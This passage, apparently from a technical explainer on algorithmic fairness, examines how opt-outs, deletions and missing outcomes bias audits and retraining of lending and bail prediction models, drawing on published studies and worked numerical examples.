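They also tested several fairness algorithms on two public datasets, Adult (on income) and COMPAS (on reoffending). They deleted training records that a simple model had rated as unlikely to get the favourable outcome, and left the test data whole. One algorithm was designed to equalise false-negative rates, the equivalent of wrongful-denial rates, between groups. On COMPAS, the gap in these rates was 0.6 points in the remaining training data and 9.9 points in the test data.

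Models often do worse on new data anyway, so a better comparison tests two versions of a model on the same people. Goel and colleagues did this for an algorithm that reweights the training data. On the Adult dataset, the gap in favourable predictions was 7 points after training on the complete data and 24 points after training on the data with deletions. Opt-outs would probably widen the gap less, since they rarely remove everyone at the low end.

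*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) explains which group is likely to lose out. Suppose lenders used to approve group B's applicants only if their files were unusually strong. Group B's good borrowers then look stronger in the data than they are in general, so the model seems to deny few of them wrongly. A developer who equalises the measured rates of wrongful denial will set group B's threshold too high. In a simulation with 100,000 loan applicants, thresholds based on approved borrowers were always stricter on the disadvantaged group than thresholds based on all applicants.

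Kallus and Zhou also studied New York's stop-and-frisk records, which cover only people the police stopped. They built a model to predict who was carrying a weapon and adjusted it to wrongly target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. When they reweighted the results to match the city's population, the rate remained 11% for non-Hispanic White people but rose to 14–15% for Black people and 20% for White Hispanic people. These estimates assume that, within a precinct and racial group, the people the police stopped resembled everyone else on the other recorded features.

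The same thing can happen with opt-outs. Suppose our lender changes group B's threshold until the model wrongly denies 10% of stayers in both groups, and this also lowers the rate for group B's leavers by 2 points, to 28%. The measured gap is now zero. But group B's full rate is 75% × 10% + 25% × 28%, or 14.5%, against 10.25% for group A, so a gap of 4.25 points remains. The original comparison was off by the same amount, so the adjustment did not reduce the error.

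The theory doesn't predict which group opt-outs will harm, because applicants choose to leave for their own reasons. Kallus and Zhou warn that the data may not be missing at random if some loan applicants take outside options that depend on their creditworthiness. The direction of the harm is uncertain even when the lender selects the applicants, as a later section on biased decision-makers explains.

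### What an audit report should state about leavers

The core of the report can fit in a small table. For the running example it would be:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who could opt out | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Opted out | 500 (5%) | 625 (25%) |
| Wrongful-denial rate among stayers | 10% | 12% |
| Possible rate if the model scored everyone | 9.5–14.5% | 9–34% |

The last two rows treat as known whether denied applicants would have repaid, which a real lender can't observe. A real report should widen the ranges to allow for those missing outcomes, and also give the approval rates, which don't depend on them.

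The report should have a separate column for people whose group is unknown, showing how many opted out and what share the model approved. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing results for people who don't disclose their group, partly because this can tighten the bounds. The report should also give the source of the group data. If the auditor estimated groups from names and addresses, readers need to know whether the auditor used a cut-off or weights, and whether anyone checked the estimates separately for people who stayed in and people who opted out.

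For human review, the lender should report each group's approval rate and typical wait, and how many people started an opt-out request without finishing it. It should show these figures next to the model's results so that readers can see whether people who opt out end up better or worse off.

The report should give each group's rate as well as the gap between groups, because a gap can close when everyone is treated worse. In Tomar's simulations, one method of equalising error rates cut the gap across combined race and sex groups by 8.7 points, but the model's accuracy fell by 13.3 points.

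Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that auditors should work out the smallest disparity they could detect in a group of a given size, instead of comparing a single number with a fixed limit. Opt-outs shrink the group, so a disparity must be larger to be detected, which is a particular problem for small groups. If 20 of a group's 60 good borrowers leave, a 12% wrongful-denial rate among the other 40 has a margin of error of about 10 points, and that margin doesn't account for the missing 20.

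Finally, the conclusion can cover only the people the figures describe. Our lender can report that its model wrongly denied 10% and 12% of the good borrowers it scored in the two groups, but not that the model treats all applicants about equally, because the lender's records are consistent with a gap of up to 24.5 points.

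## Retraining a model on the people who stayed

The lender also trains its next model on its records, so opt-outs can affect who gets a loan as well as audit results. The damage depends on why people opt out. To isolate the effect of opt-outs, the first examples below assume that the lender sees the outcome for everyone who stayed, including people it would normally have denied.

### When only recorded features affect who leaves

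If the opt-outs are missing at random, stayers and leavers with the same file repay at the same rate. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that changing the share of each kind of applicant in the data doesn't change the best prediction for any kind. The proof requires that every kind still appears and that the model is flexible enough to fit each one separately.

It also assumes unlimited data, which no lender has. If 400 applicants have similar files and 10% of them default, the margin of error on that default rate is about 3 percentage points. If 300 of them opt out, the margin rises to about 6 points.

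If the model is too simple, there is a second problem. Suppose equal numbers of applicants have zero, one and two missed payments, and the model must add the same amount of risk for each missed payment. It therefore fits a straight line to a relation that is really curved. Now suppose 90% of the people with two missed payments opt out, and everyone else stays:

| Missed payments | True default risk | Line fitted to everyone | Line fitted to stayers |
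|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 13.3% | 11.3% |
| 2 | 25% | 23.3% | 18.3% |

The stayers with two missed payments still default 25% of the time. But there are so few of them that the best line for the stayers as a whole fits them badly. A model with a separate estimate for each row would learn 25% whether it was trained on everyone or only on the stayers.

### When leaving also depends on the outcome

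If good and bad borrowers with the same file leave at different rates, even a perfectly flexible model with unlimited data learns the wrong relation for applicants as a whole. Bayes' rule shows by how much. Among people with the same features, the share of stayers who would repay is:

P(Y = 1 | X, A, O = 0) = P(O = 0 | X, A, Y = 1) × P(Y = 1 | X, A) / P(O = 0 | X, A)

The share who would default has the same form, with Y = 0 in place of Y = 1. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels the denominator and leaves:

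odds of repaying among stayers = true odds of repaying × stay ratio

Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same file and a true default risk of 10%. Of the 900 who would repay, 80% stay (720 people), and of the 100 who would default, 95% stay (95 people). The model therefore learns a default risk of 95/815, or 11.7%. The formula gives the same risk. It multiplies the true odds of repaying, 9 to 1, by the stay ratio, 0.80/0.95 (0.84), which gives odds of 7.6 to 1.

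Even a small error like this changes decisions near the threshold. If the lender requires an 85% chance of repaying and the stay ratio is 0.84 for everyone, the retrained model denies all applicants whose true chance is between 85% and about 87%.

For the people who stayed, though, 11.7% is the correct risk. The error appears only if the lender uses the model where nobody can opt out, or if a new notice changes who opts out.

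If the stay ratio is the same for everyone, it multiplies all applicants' odds by the same number. The predictions are then poorly calibrated for the full population, but their order doesn't change. In a logistic regression, only the constant term changes. A lender that knew the ratio could correct the predictions by dividing the odds by it, but the lender's records don't contain the ratio (a later section tests a range of values).

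A stay ratio that varies between kinds of applicants can also make a model rank applicants in the wrong order. In one scenario for the 1,500 phone applicants in group B, the stay ratio was 0.64, so a true repayment rate of 86% looked like 80%. A model trained on stayers ranks these applicants below online applicants with a true repayment rate of 83% and a stay ratio of 1, although the online applicants are the worse risk. It also denies the phone applicants, whom an accurate model would have approved.

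### How errors could drive a group out

So far, the model hasn't influenced who opts out. If it does, retraining could make a bad model worse. Suppose group B notices that the model treats it badly and more of its members leave. The next model then has less data on group B and makes more errors, which drives out more people.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) simulated a model that was repeatedly retrained on the users who stayed. Two groups started at equal size, and each gained 1,000 new users a round. In each round, the share of a group's users who left equalled the model's error rate for that group. The first model was about equally accurate for both groups. Chance fluctuations then made one group slightly smaller, and each retraining favoured the larger group a little more. After 500 rounds, the smaller group supplied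 almost none of the data, and the model performed poorly for it.

An even simpler example in the same paper shows why the balance can be unstable. Half the users are at −1 and half at +1, and the model must use one number for everyone. A user's error is the squared distance to that number, and the share who return next round is e^(−error). If the number is 0, both groups have an error of 1 and 37% of each group returns. If the +1 group grows slightly, the best number moves towards it, so a larger share of that group returns and a smaller share of the other does. With these figures, a small imbalance grows by about 10% a round.

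Later work applies the idea to loans. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, allow for people leaving because of rejections as well as errors. In their model, a group's size changes as follows:

people next round = people this round × share who stay + new arrivals

If 1,000 people join each group every round, and 80% of group A and 60% of group B stay, the groups settle at 5,000 and 2,500 people. Steady arrivals stop group B from disappearing, but it ends up half the size of group A. If retraining also makes the model better for whichever group is growing, the gap between the two shares widens every round.

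Zhang and colleagues also found that a fairness adjustment preserves the mix of groups only if it equalises whatever makes people leave. For example, equalising approval rates won't keep people who leave because of errors.

More recently, Saig and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, studied what happens if groups with more accurate predictions grow at the expense of the others. They proved that if every retraining finds the most accurate model available, the only stable outcome is for one group to remain. Overall accuracy ends up at least as high as it started, because the people who are left are easier to predict. Real training methods sometimes let groups coexist. In one experiment, the two groups were ordinary and mirrored photographs. A model trained on an equal mix was 93.5% accurate, compared with 92.6% when only one group remained, but the mix was unstable in simulation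 until they reweighted the training data.

All these studies simulated people's departures. Hashimoto and colleagues came closest to observing real departures. They asked 1,000 crowd workers to try different autocomplete systems and say whether they would keep using them, then simulated later rounds from the answers because running the full loop online would have cost too much.

The loop seems likely to be weaker for loans, because most people apply rarely and a denied applicant can't tell whether the model made a mistake. In the survey experiment by Wang and colleagues, job seekers also valued an opt-out about equally at low and high error rates. So a slow drift seems more likely than a collapse, although publicity about a biased model could change that quickly.

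### When the loop dies out

Suppose a new notice permanently reduces the number of group B's stayers each year by 100. With less data, the next model is slightly worse for group B, so another 50 people leave, then 25, and so on. Each loss causes a smaller one, so the number of stayers levels off at 200 fewer than before the notice. If the first loss instead led to 120 more departures, and those to another 144, the number would keep falling.

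This is more likely if people react weakly to errors, or if most applicants are new and haven't heard about earlier ones. It is also more likely if the model can fit each group well without worsening its predictions for the other, since losing some of group B's records then reduces only precision. If the law forbids the lender to use group membership as a feature, the model can fit each group well only through other features.

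Hashimoto and colleagues instead proposed training the model to do well on the people it predicts worst, rather than on the average person. In their simulation of the autocomplete system, this raised the minority group's retention from 70% to 85%. However, they consider the method unsuitable for loans because the people it protects may not belong to the groups that have historically faced discrimination.

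A model can also affect outcomes directly. If a lender charges more interest to people with low scores, it may cause some of the defaults that the model predicted. Hardt studies loops of this kind, in which the average outcome is a stable part plus β times the current prediction. Each retraining multiplies the remaining error by β:

next prediction = stable part + β × current prediction

If β is 0.5, a prediction that starts 8 points from its final value will be 4 points away after one retraining and 2 after the next. The prediction settles if β is between −1 and 1. If β is larger than 1, a penalty on large predictions can still make it settle, but at a different value.

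Predictions can stop changing from one retraining to the next and still be wrong. With the constant stay ratio in the earlier example, the lender could retrain every year and estimate a default risk of 11.7% each time.

### New labels from loan officers

Opt-outs can also add information. A loan officer may approve someone who opted out and whom the model would have denied, and the lender then learns whether that person repays. If everyone had stayed, the data would not have included that repayment label.

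These labels are valuable because a model that learns only from the people it accepts can stay biased indefinitely. *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2021) proves that such a model overestimates the typical scores of both good and bad applicants, and that accepting some low-scoring applicants at random would correct this in the long run.

Loan officers don't approve people at random, though. Suppose 200 leavers have the same file, and 150 of them (75%) would repay. Officers talk to them and approve 100, of whom 90 repay. A model trained on those 100 labels would learn that people with this file repay 90% of the time. If the lender then approved every stayer with the same file, it would expect 10% to default, but 25% would default if those stayers resembled the leavers.

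The stay ratio formula also describes this error if we replace staying with being approved. The officers approved 90 of the 150 good borrowers (60%) and 10 of the 50 bad ones (20%), a ratio of 3. The true odds of repaying are 3 to 1, so the odds among approved leavers are 9 to 1, a 90% repayment rate. More skilled officers make the error larger because they are better at picking out good borrowers in ways the file doesn't record.

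The labels are most useful if the officers relied only on recorded facts, because the labels are then missing at random given those facts. Writing down what an applicant told the officer helps explain the approval. But nobody asked the people who stayed those questions, so the lender can't simply add the answers to its model as a new feature.

Even selective labels narrow the worst-case bounds. Of the 200 leavers, 90 are known to have repaid and 10 to have defaulted, so the repayment rate for all 200 must be between 45% and 95%.

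Leavers may also get different loans. If officers offer them smaller loans or more help with repayments, their outcomes don't show what would happen under the model's usual terms. *Bridging the Gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem with models that predict long-term unemployment. If some jobseekers used to get priority support, a model trained on their outcomes will underestimate their risk once that support goes to others.

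The lender should therefore record which labels came from officers and train the model both with and without them. It can also compare repayment rates for stayers and leavers whose files are so strong that both the model and the officers would approve almost all of them. If the rates differ, the lender shouldn't pool the two sets of labels. Similar rates are only weak reassurance, because officers are much more selective with weaker files. In California, the ban on processing leavers' data may rule out training on the leavers' labels at all.

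### What happened when travel websites asked for consent

The best field evidence on how a privacy choice affects a working prediction model comes from online travel. *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) uses data from a company that predicted whether visitors to travel websites would buy something there. The company tracked visitors with cookies, small files that identify a web browser, and could show them advertisements for competitors if a purchase seemed unlikely.

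From 25 May 2018, the GDPR required websites to obtain consent for this tracking. Aridor and colleagues compared sites in five large European countries with sites in the United States, Canada and Russia, from mid-April to mid-July. The company trained a separate model for each site, so a change in Europe couldn't affect the models elsewhere.

The number of cookies the company saw in Europe fell by about 12.5%, and recorded searches fell by 10.7%. These figures include sites that didn't yet comply with the law, so the drop was probably larger on sites that gave visitors a real choice.

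The remaining visitors were easier to follow. Before the change, about 6% of European cookies reappeared four weeks later. Afterward, this share rose by roughly 8%, or half a percentage point. Aridor and colleagues give two explanations. Infrequent visitors may have been less willing to consent. Also, some people had been deleting or blocking cookies to protect their privacy, so each of their visits looked like a new person. When they refused consent instead, these false one-visit customers disappeared from the data.

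The share of searches that led to a purchase rose by 0.9 percentage points from about 10%, a borderline significant increase. The average predicted chance of a purchase barely changed. The mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted chance and the outcome, rose significantly. The AUC, which measures ranking, rose by 0.012, but this could be due to chance. Given the margin of error, a fall in AUC of more than about 0.01 is unlikely.

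So calibration got worse but ranking didn't, as a constant stay ratio would produce. But the cause differed from the loan example's. The company trained its models on a moving window of recent data, so at first they still reflected visitors from before the change. The squared error later began to fall as newer data replaced the old. In the loan example, retraining on the people who stayed makes the model wrong for the population as a whole.

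This result is only mildly reassuring for lenders. Aridor and colleagues measured predictions for the visitors who remained, and nobody knows how well the models would have predicted the others. The company also saw whether each remaining visitor made a purchase, while a lender can't see whether the people it denies would have repaid. Part of the benefit also came from removing false identities, which loan applications rarely contain.

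### Deletion requests concentrated in one group

A deletion request can remove someone from the training data after they have accepted the model's decision. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes retraining a model from scratch without a person's record as the ideal way to remove their influence on it. Researchers call faster approximations of this *machine unlearning*. If the method works, the next model is what it would have been if the person had never been in the training data.

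*Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that deletion requests are unlikely to be random, because people may coordinate their requests or react to how other people's deletions changed the model. If a company updates its model after each request, someone who decided to stay can see the effect and change their mind, but if it handles all requests in one batch and then publishes a final model, that person sees the effect too late to act on it.

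The closest experiments come from *federated learning*, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. If one organisation drops out, the shared model loses that organisation's records, much as a lender's model would lose records if many people in one group asked for deletion. *Revealing the influence of participant failures on model quality* (2026) found that the model performed significantly worse on the missing organisation's data, though the drop was smaller when more organisations took part. *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2025) found little loss in performance when the other organisations held similar data. So if many people in group B delete their records, the harm probably depends on whether the people who remain have similar files and repay at similar rates.

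Removing one group can also affect the others. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) examines image models that are made to forget a demographic group. Such a model may then assign pictures of people in that group to related groups that it still recognises. A loan model doesn't classify people by group, so it wouldn't make this exact error. The paper is still a reason to check every group after a large batch of deletions, including groups that made few requests.

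None of these experiments involved credit decisions. The deletions by Goel and colleagues, described in the previous section, are closer to that subject, but real requests may follow a different pattern.

### Checks before each retraining

Companies often retrain a model to keep it up to date, but Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues advise caution when the model strongly influences its own future data. In their example of predictive policing, if police send more officers to an area because of a model's predictions, they may make more arrests there whatever the true crime rate. The next model then counts those arrests as evidence of crime. The researchers recommend continuous monitoring and suggest that institutions could require periodic re-approval.

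For a model with opt-outs, the lender should make these comparisons before it replaces the current version:

| What to compare | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Labelled records in each group and channel, now and at the last retraining | A group's records fall faster than its applications |
| Accuracy overall and in each group | Overall accuracy rises while a shrinking group's accuracy falls |
| Opt-out rates before and after the last model change | Opt-outs rise most in the groups that the new model denies more often |
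| Predicted and actual repayment among stayers | A gap appears after a change to the opt-out notice or form |
| The share of labels that come from loan officers, and the officers' approval rate | Either one changes sharply |

*Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) gives the reason for comparing overall accuracy with each group's accuracy. As a badly served group shrinks, it counts for less in the overall figure.

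Records from before the right to opt out took effect are a useful test set, if the lender may still use them. They include the kinds of people who would now opt out. The lender can run the current model and its proposed replacement on them and compare the errors in each group. The records become less relevant as the economy changes, and they lack outcomes for denied applicants.

The lender can also keep a fixed set of test files and record how each new version scores them. Hardt shows how to estimate the strength of feedback from three successive versions. For each file, let d₁ be the change in the prediction from the first version to the second, and d₂ the change from the second to the third. Then:

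feedback = sum of (d₁ × d₂) / sum of d₁²

If the predicted default risk of every file rises by 4 points and then by 2, the feedback is 0.5. The changes are shrinking, and the predictions should rise about 2 more points in total before they settle. Feedback above 1 means the changes are growing.

This estimate assumes that nothing else is changing. A recession or a new opt-out form could produce the same pattern, and small changes between versions may be noise. So the lender should investigate a high value before retraining again.

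## What refused loans and bail decisions show about unseen outcomes

The running example could show every error because it included invented outcomes that a real lender would never see. Researchers have observed such outcomes in a few cases. Some lenders have approved people they would normally refuse, and courts assign defendants to judges who differ in how many people they release. These cases concern people whom somebody else turned down rather than people who opted out, but they are the best evidence on how wrong a model's figures can be when outcomes are missing and how much of the error statistical methods can remove.

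### How reject inference works

Lenders have several methods for estimating how refused applicants would have repaid, which they call *reject inference*. Suppose a lender sorts 1,000 applicants into two bands by score:

| Score band | Applicants | Approved | Approved and repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 540 | 513 (95%) |
| Low | 400 | 100 | 80 (80%) |

Of the 640 people it approved, 93% repaid. The lender wants to know the rate for all 1,000.

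*Reweighting* lets approved applicants stand in for refused ones in the same band. The lender divides the number of applicants in a band by the number approved and gives each approved applicant that weight. In the low band, the lender approved 100 of 400 applicants, so each approved applicant counts as four people. The weighted repayment rate is 89%. The lender trains a new model on the approved applicants with these weights.

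*Extrapolation* adds the refused applicants to the data with predicted labels. The lender trains a model on the approved applicants and uses it to predict each refused applicant's chance of repaying. It marks those above a cut-off as repayers and the rest as defaulters, then trains a second model on all the applicants. In this example, the first model gives the 300 refused applicants in the low band an 80% chance of repaying. If the cut-off is 75%, the lender marks all 300 as repayers, and its estimate for the 1,000 rises to 95%. Real scores vary within a band, so the effect is usually less extreme.

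*Imputation* means filling in missing values, and lenders also do it with assumptions or outside data. The crudest version counts every refused applicant as a defaulter, which gives an estimate of 59% here. In *parcelling*, the lender assumes that refused applicants default somewhat more often than approved ones in the same band. If it assumes they default 1.5 times as often, the estimate is 86%. A lender can also look up how the people it refused repaid other lenders. *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2002) reports that Ash and Meester tried this with business leases, and that this brought the estimated share of bad cases considerably closer to the truth.

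Now suppose the refused applicants in the low band would have repaid only 60% of the time, because staff had refused them partly for reasons the score left out. The true rate for all 1,000 is then 83%. Reweighting removed less than half of the error, and parcelling came closer only because the guess happened to be good. Reweighting and extrapolation both assume that the outcomes are missing at random, which isn't true here.

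### A lender that approved almost everyone

Crook and Banasik could check such estimates against data from a British lender that gave credit to nearly everyone who applied during a period in 1997. The lender occasionally accepted the cost of lending to poor risks to get a complete dataset. It also recorded which applicants it would normally have refused, about a third of the 12,208. An applicant counted as bad if the lender sent the account to debt recovery within 12 months.

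*Sample selection bias in credit scoring models* (Banasik, Crook and Thomas, 2003) compared a model trained only on normally acceptable applicants with one trained on all applicants, and found "only a minimal difference" in accuracy at the lender's usual cut-off. In Crook and Banasik's version of the comparison, the AUC on a test sample of all kinds of applicants was 0.782 for the first model and 0.784 for the second. Nearly 30% of the normally acceptable applicants turned out to be bad borrowers. *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2007) suggests that the difference was small because the first model already had plenty of these borrowers to learn from.

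The missing outcomes mattered more for testing than for training. The model trained on acceptable applicants classified 76% of cases correctly when the test sample contained only acceptable applicants, but 71% when it contained all applicants.

A stricter lender would have less varied data. To see what would happen to it, Crook and Banasik built an acceptance rule from the 2,540 Scottish applicants and used it to rank the 9,668 from England and Wales. In the best-ranked fifth, 89% of applicants were good, compared with 45% in the worst. They then trained and tested models as if the lender had approved only the top fifth, the top two-fifths, and so on:

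| Share approved | AUC when tested on approved applicants | AUC when tested on all applicants | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.865 | 0.782 | 0.083 |
| 40% | 0.825 | 0.793 | 0.032 |
| 60% | 0.818 | 0.801 | 0.017 |
| 80% | 0.811 | 0.804 | 0.007 |
| 100% | 0.805 | 0.805 | None |

Missing outcomes distorted the lender's estimate of its model's performance more than they reduced the performance itself. Even for the strictest lender, training on a fifth of the applicants lowered the AUC by only 0.023, from 0.805 to 0.782, while testing on that fifth overstated the AUC by 0.083.

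The share of correct classifications follows a similar pattern. The strictest lender would have measured 89% on its own approved applicants, but its model was right for only 70% of all applicants. Approving everyone would have been right for 67%. With outcomes for all applicants, the model would have been right for just under 74%. The lender could have achieved about two-thirds of that improvement by knowing only the share of all applicants who were bad and using it to set a better cut-off.

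Neither correction helped much. For the strictest lender, reweighting lowered the AUC on all applicants from 0.782 to 0.737. Extrapolation left accuracy almost unchanged, and Crook and Banasik call it "both useless and harmless".

Banasik and Crook later worked out what had gone wrong with reweighting. The strictest rule approved 1,289 of the 6,446 applicants in the training data. Computing the weights required estimating each person's chance of approval, and 167 of the approved applicants had estimates typical of people the rule would refuse. The weights made those 167 represent 5,157 people. By the paper's counts, however, 90% of the 167 were good, compared with 61% of the applicants whom the rule refused. The rule had approved the 167 because of strengths that the estimates left out, so they were poor substitutes for people without those strengths. A selection model, which is designed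 to allow for such hidden strengths and is explained in the next section, brought no noticeable benefit either.

This evidence all comes from one lender's applicants, and other studies give correction more support. Marshall, Tang and Milne (2010) used data from a major UK retail bank and found that allowing for selection improved default forecasts by an economically significant amount. *The impact of a sample bias on consumer credit scoring performance* studied a mail-order company that sold on credit and found that sample bias significantly affected both accuracy and profit.

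### Loans granted at random

A lender can learn how refused applicants would repay by approving a small random sample of applicants whatever their scores. Monedo, a company that made very small loans in Spain, did this for 1,967 applicants, and Kozodoi and colleagues used the results to check several corrections. In the random sample, 66% of borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the 39,579 borrowers Monedo had approved after scoring them. The 66% figure has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points and requires no assumption about why anyone was refused.

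Kozodoi and colleagues then asked how well Monedo could have estimated a model's performance without the random loans. Estimates from approved borrowers typically missed the model's true AUC, about 0.80, by 0.12. Reweighting the approved borrowers did slightly worse. A procedure that they call Bayesian evaluation reduced the typical error to 0.01:

1. Keep the real outcomes of the approved applicants.
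2. For each refused applicant, take the chance of default from an existing score and draw an outcome at random with that chance.
3. Compute the AUC, or any other measure, on all the applicants together.
4. Repeat with new random draws until the average settles.

It's a little surprising that this works so well, because the existing score comes from a model that was itself trained on selected borrowers. The improvement was smaller in a simulation where the researchers knew every outcome. Testing on approved applicants gave an estimated default rate of about 1% for the model's future borrowers, but the true rate was 21%. Bayesian evaluation removed roughly half of that error. Even very inaccurate scores gave better estimates than leaving out the refused applicants.

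Training was harder to improve. The next table gives the average default rate among the applicants in the random sample whom each model would have approved, if the lender approved between 20% and 40% of them:

| How the model treated refused applicants in training | Default rate among those it would approve |
|---|---|
| Left them out | 23.9% |
| Counted them all as defaulters | 31.4% |
| Extrapolation with a cut-off | 24.6% |
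| Parcelling | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 23.5% |
| Kozodoi and colleagues' own method | 22.1% |

The method adds only some refused applicants to the training data. It skips those who are very unlike the approved applicants, because predictions for them are unreliable, and those who are very similar, because they add little. Of the rest, it labels only those whose predicted outcome is fairly clear. In the simulation, it recovered about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the missing outcomes. The best versions labelled between 3% and 9% of the refused applicants. Labelling all of them made the data look representative again, but the harm from wrong labels outweighed the benefit of better balance.

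Kozodoi and colleagues also estimated that, on an average loan of $375, better training added about $3 of profit, while better evaluation added about $29 if the lender used it to decide how many applicants to approve. The British data also suggest that a lender with limited time should improve its evaluation before its training data.

### Gaps between groups

Unlike those studies, *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) compares two groups, applicants from the most disadvantaged quarter of regions and everyone else. It uses 7,414 applications for personal loans from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Applicants from the disadvantaged regions made 21.7% of the applications but received 19.7% of the loans that went ahead.

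The bank knew the outcome for only the 45% of applications that led to a loan, so the researchers simulated the rest. They used a fifth of the data to train one model to predict which applications led to a loan and another to predict default. With these models, they generated a decision and an outcome for every other applicant, then hid the outcomes of those without a simulated loan. They trained several kinds of model on the data that remained.

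Testing the models only on people with loans understated the gap in average predicted risk between the two kinds of region, whichever method produced the model. It also overstated the AUC of models trained only on people with loans. Models that used extrapolated outcomes for the other applicants ranked people better than models that left those applicants out.

Extrapolation therefore looks much more useful here than in the British data, but the simulation's design made extrapolation easier. Coston and colleagues generated each outcome from the recorded features alone, so outcomes were missing at random. The finding about testing is more worrying because the measured gap was too small even under this helpful assumption.

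### Contraction: making a lenient judge stricter

Bail raises the same problem, since a court finds out whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if the judge releases them before trial. US judges can often consult a model's prediction, and according to Liu and colleagues, over 60% of Americans live in places that use such tools. Researchers who want to test whether a model would decide better than judges have to deal with the missing outcomes of defendants who were jailed before trial.

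*Contraction*, which Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed in their 2017 paper on selective labels, makes use of the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants:

| | Released | Released and missed a hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 90 |
| Strict judge | 700 | 56 |
| Lenient judge's releases, minus the 200 the model rates riskiest | 700 | 40 |

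The court knows how all 900 people released by the lenient judge behaved. The analyst uses the model to rank them by risk and removes the riskiest 200, as if they had been jailed. That leaves 700 people, the same number the strict judge released. If the 200 include 50 of the 90 people who missed a hearing, 40 remain, so the model does better than the strict judge, whose releases led to 56 missed hearings. The analyst can make this comparison without guessing anyone's outcome.

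The method can only simulate jailing more people than the lenient judge did. It can't show what would happen if the model released 950 people, because nobody knows how the 100 people the lenient judge jailed would have behaved if released. The result also measures the model combined with the lenient judge's decisions, rather than the model alone.

The comparison requires the two judges to see similar defendants, which is plausible when a court assigns cases by rota. It also requires them to differ in leniency and not in skill. Suppose the lenient judge were unusually good at spotting people who would miss a hearing. Many of the 100 people that judge jailed would then be such people, and the comparison would wrongly count their removal as the model's work.

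Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used contraction in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* on cases from New York City, where they had data on 758,027 defendants. They compared judges who worked in the same borough, in the same month and on the same day of the week, since these judges saw similar people. The extra defendants whom stricter judges jailed came from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just from the next-riskiest, so a model could do much better. Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released then missed a hearing.

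The study's best-known figures are that a model could reduce missed hearings by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more missed hearings. The model behind these figures sorted all defendants afresh and would release some whom the judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar files instead of using contraction. They then checked how the results changed if the jailed defendants were riskier than their files suggested.

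### Extrapolating across judges

Judges' leniency can also be used to estimate how all defendants would behave, including those whom every judge would jail. Suppose a court assigns cases at random to three judges:

| | Share of defendants released | Share of those released who miss a hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 70% | 12% |
| Middle judge | 80% | 14% |
| Lenient judge | 90% | 16% |

The rate of missed hearings rises by 2 percentage points for each 10-point increase in the release rate. If this pattern continues, a judge who released everyone would see 18% of defendants miss a hearing and 82% return.

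An analyst can use that number to calculate a wrongful-denial rate. The strict judge releases 70% of defendants, and 88% of those return, which is 61.6% of all defendants. Since 82% of all defendants would return if released, the strict judge has jailed 20.4 of every 82 who would have come back, or about 25%. The analyst can calculate a model's rate in the same way. For each judge, the analyst finds the share of released defendants who returned but whom the model would have jailed, then extends the trend across judges to full release. If the trend reaches 9% at that point, the model's wrongful-denial rate is 9/82, or about 11%.

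Without the straight line, the lenient judge's cases show only that between 14.4% and 24.4% of defendants would miss a hearing if released. The line gives a single figure by assuming how many of the 10% whom even the lenient judge jails would miss one. This assumption is safer when the most lenient judges release almost everyone.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) applied this approach to a model trained on New York City bail cases. It compared white and Black defendants with the same true potential for pretrial misconduct, including people for whom no outcome existed. The model recommended release for white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than for Black defendants, even though its training data didn't include race.

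### When biased decisions favour the group they harmed

It may seem obvious that a model will copy the prejudices of the people whose decisions produced its data. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that it can do the opposite. Their model of a biased decision-maker, written for a loan officer, is:

approve a group A applicant if P(Y = 1 | X, U) ≥ c
approve a group B applicant if P(Y = 1 | X, U) ≥ c + τ

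U is what the officer learns about the applicant that is not in the file, c is the usual standard, and τ is the extra chance of repayment that the officer demands from group B.

Suppose 100 people in each group have identical files. After talking to them, the officer can tell that 50 in each group have a 95% chance of repaying and 50 have a 75% chance. The officer requires at least a 70% chance from group A, so all 100 are approved and 85% of them repay. The officer requires at least 80% from group B, so only the stronger 50 are approved and 95% of them repay. A model trained on these loans predicts, from the same file, an 85% chance of repayment in group A and a 95% chance in group B. Greater discrimination against group B therefore raises the model's estimate of how likely its applicants are to repay.

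Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*. It requires three things: outcomes exist only for people the officer approves, the officer holds one group to a higher standard, and the officer sees facts that the model doesn't. It still occurs if the officer's judgement has some random error, but it disappears if the lender trains the model on a different label. A model trained to predict the officer's approvals would give these applicants a 100% chance of approval in group A and 50% in group B. A model trained to count everyone without a loan as a defaulter would predict repayment rates of 85% for group A and 47.5% for group B.

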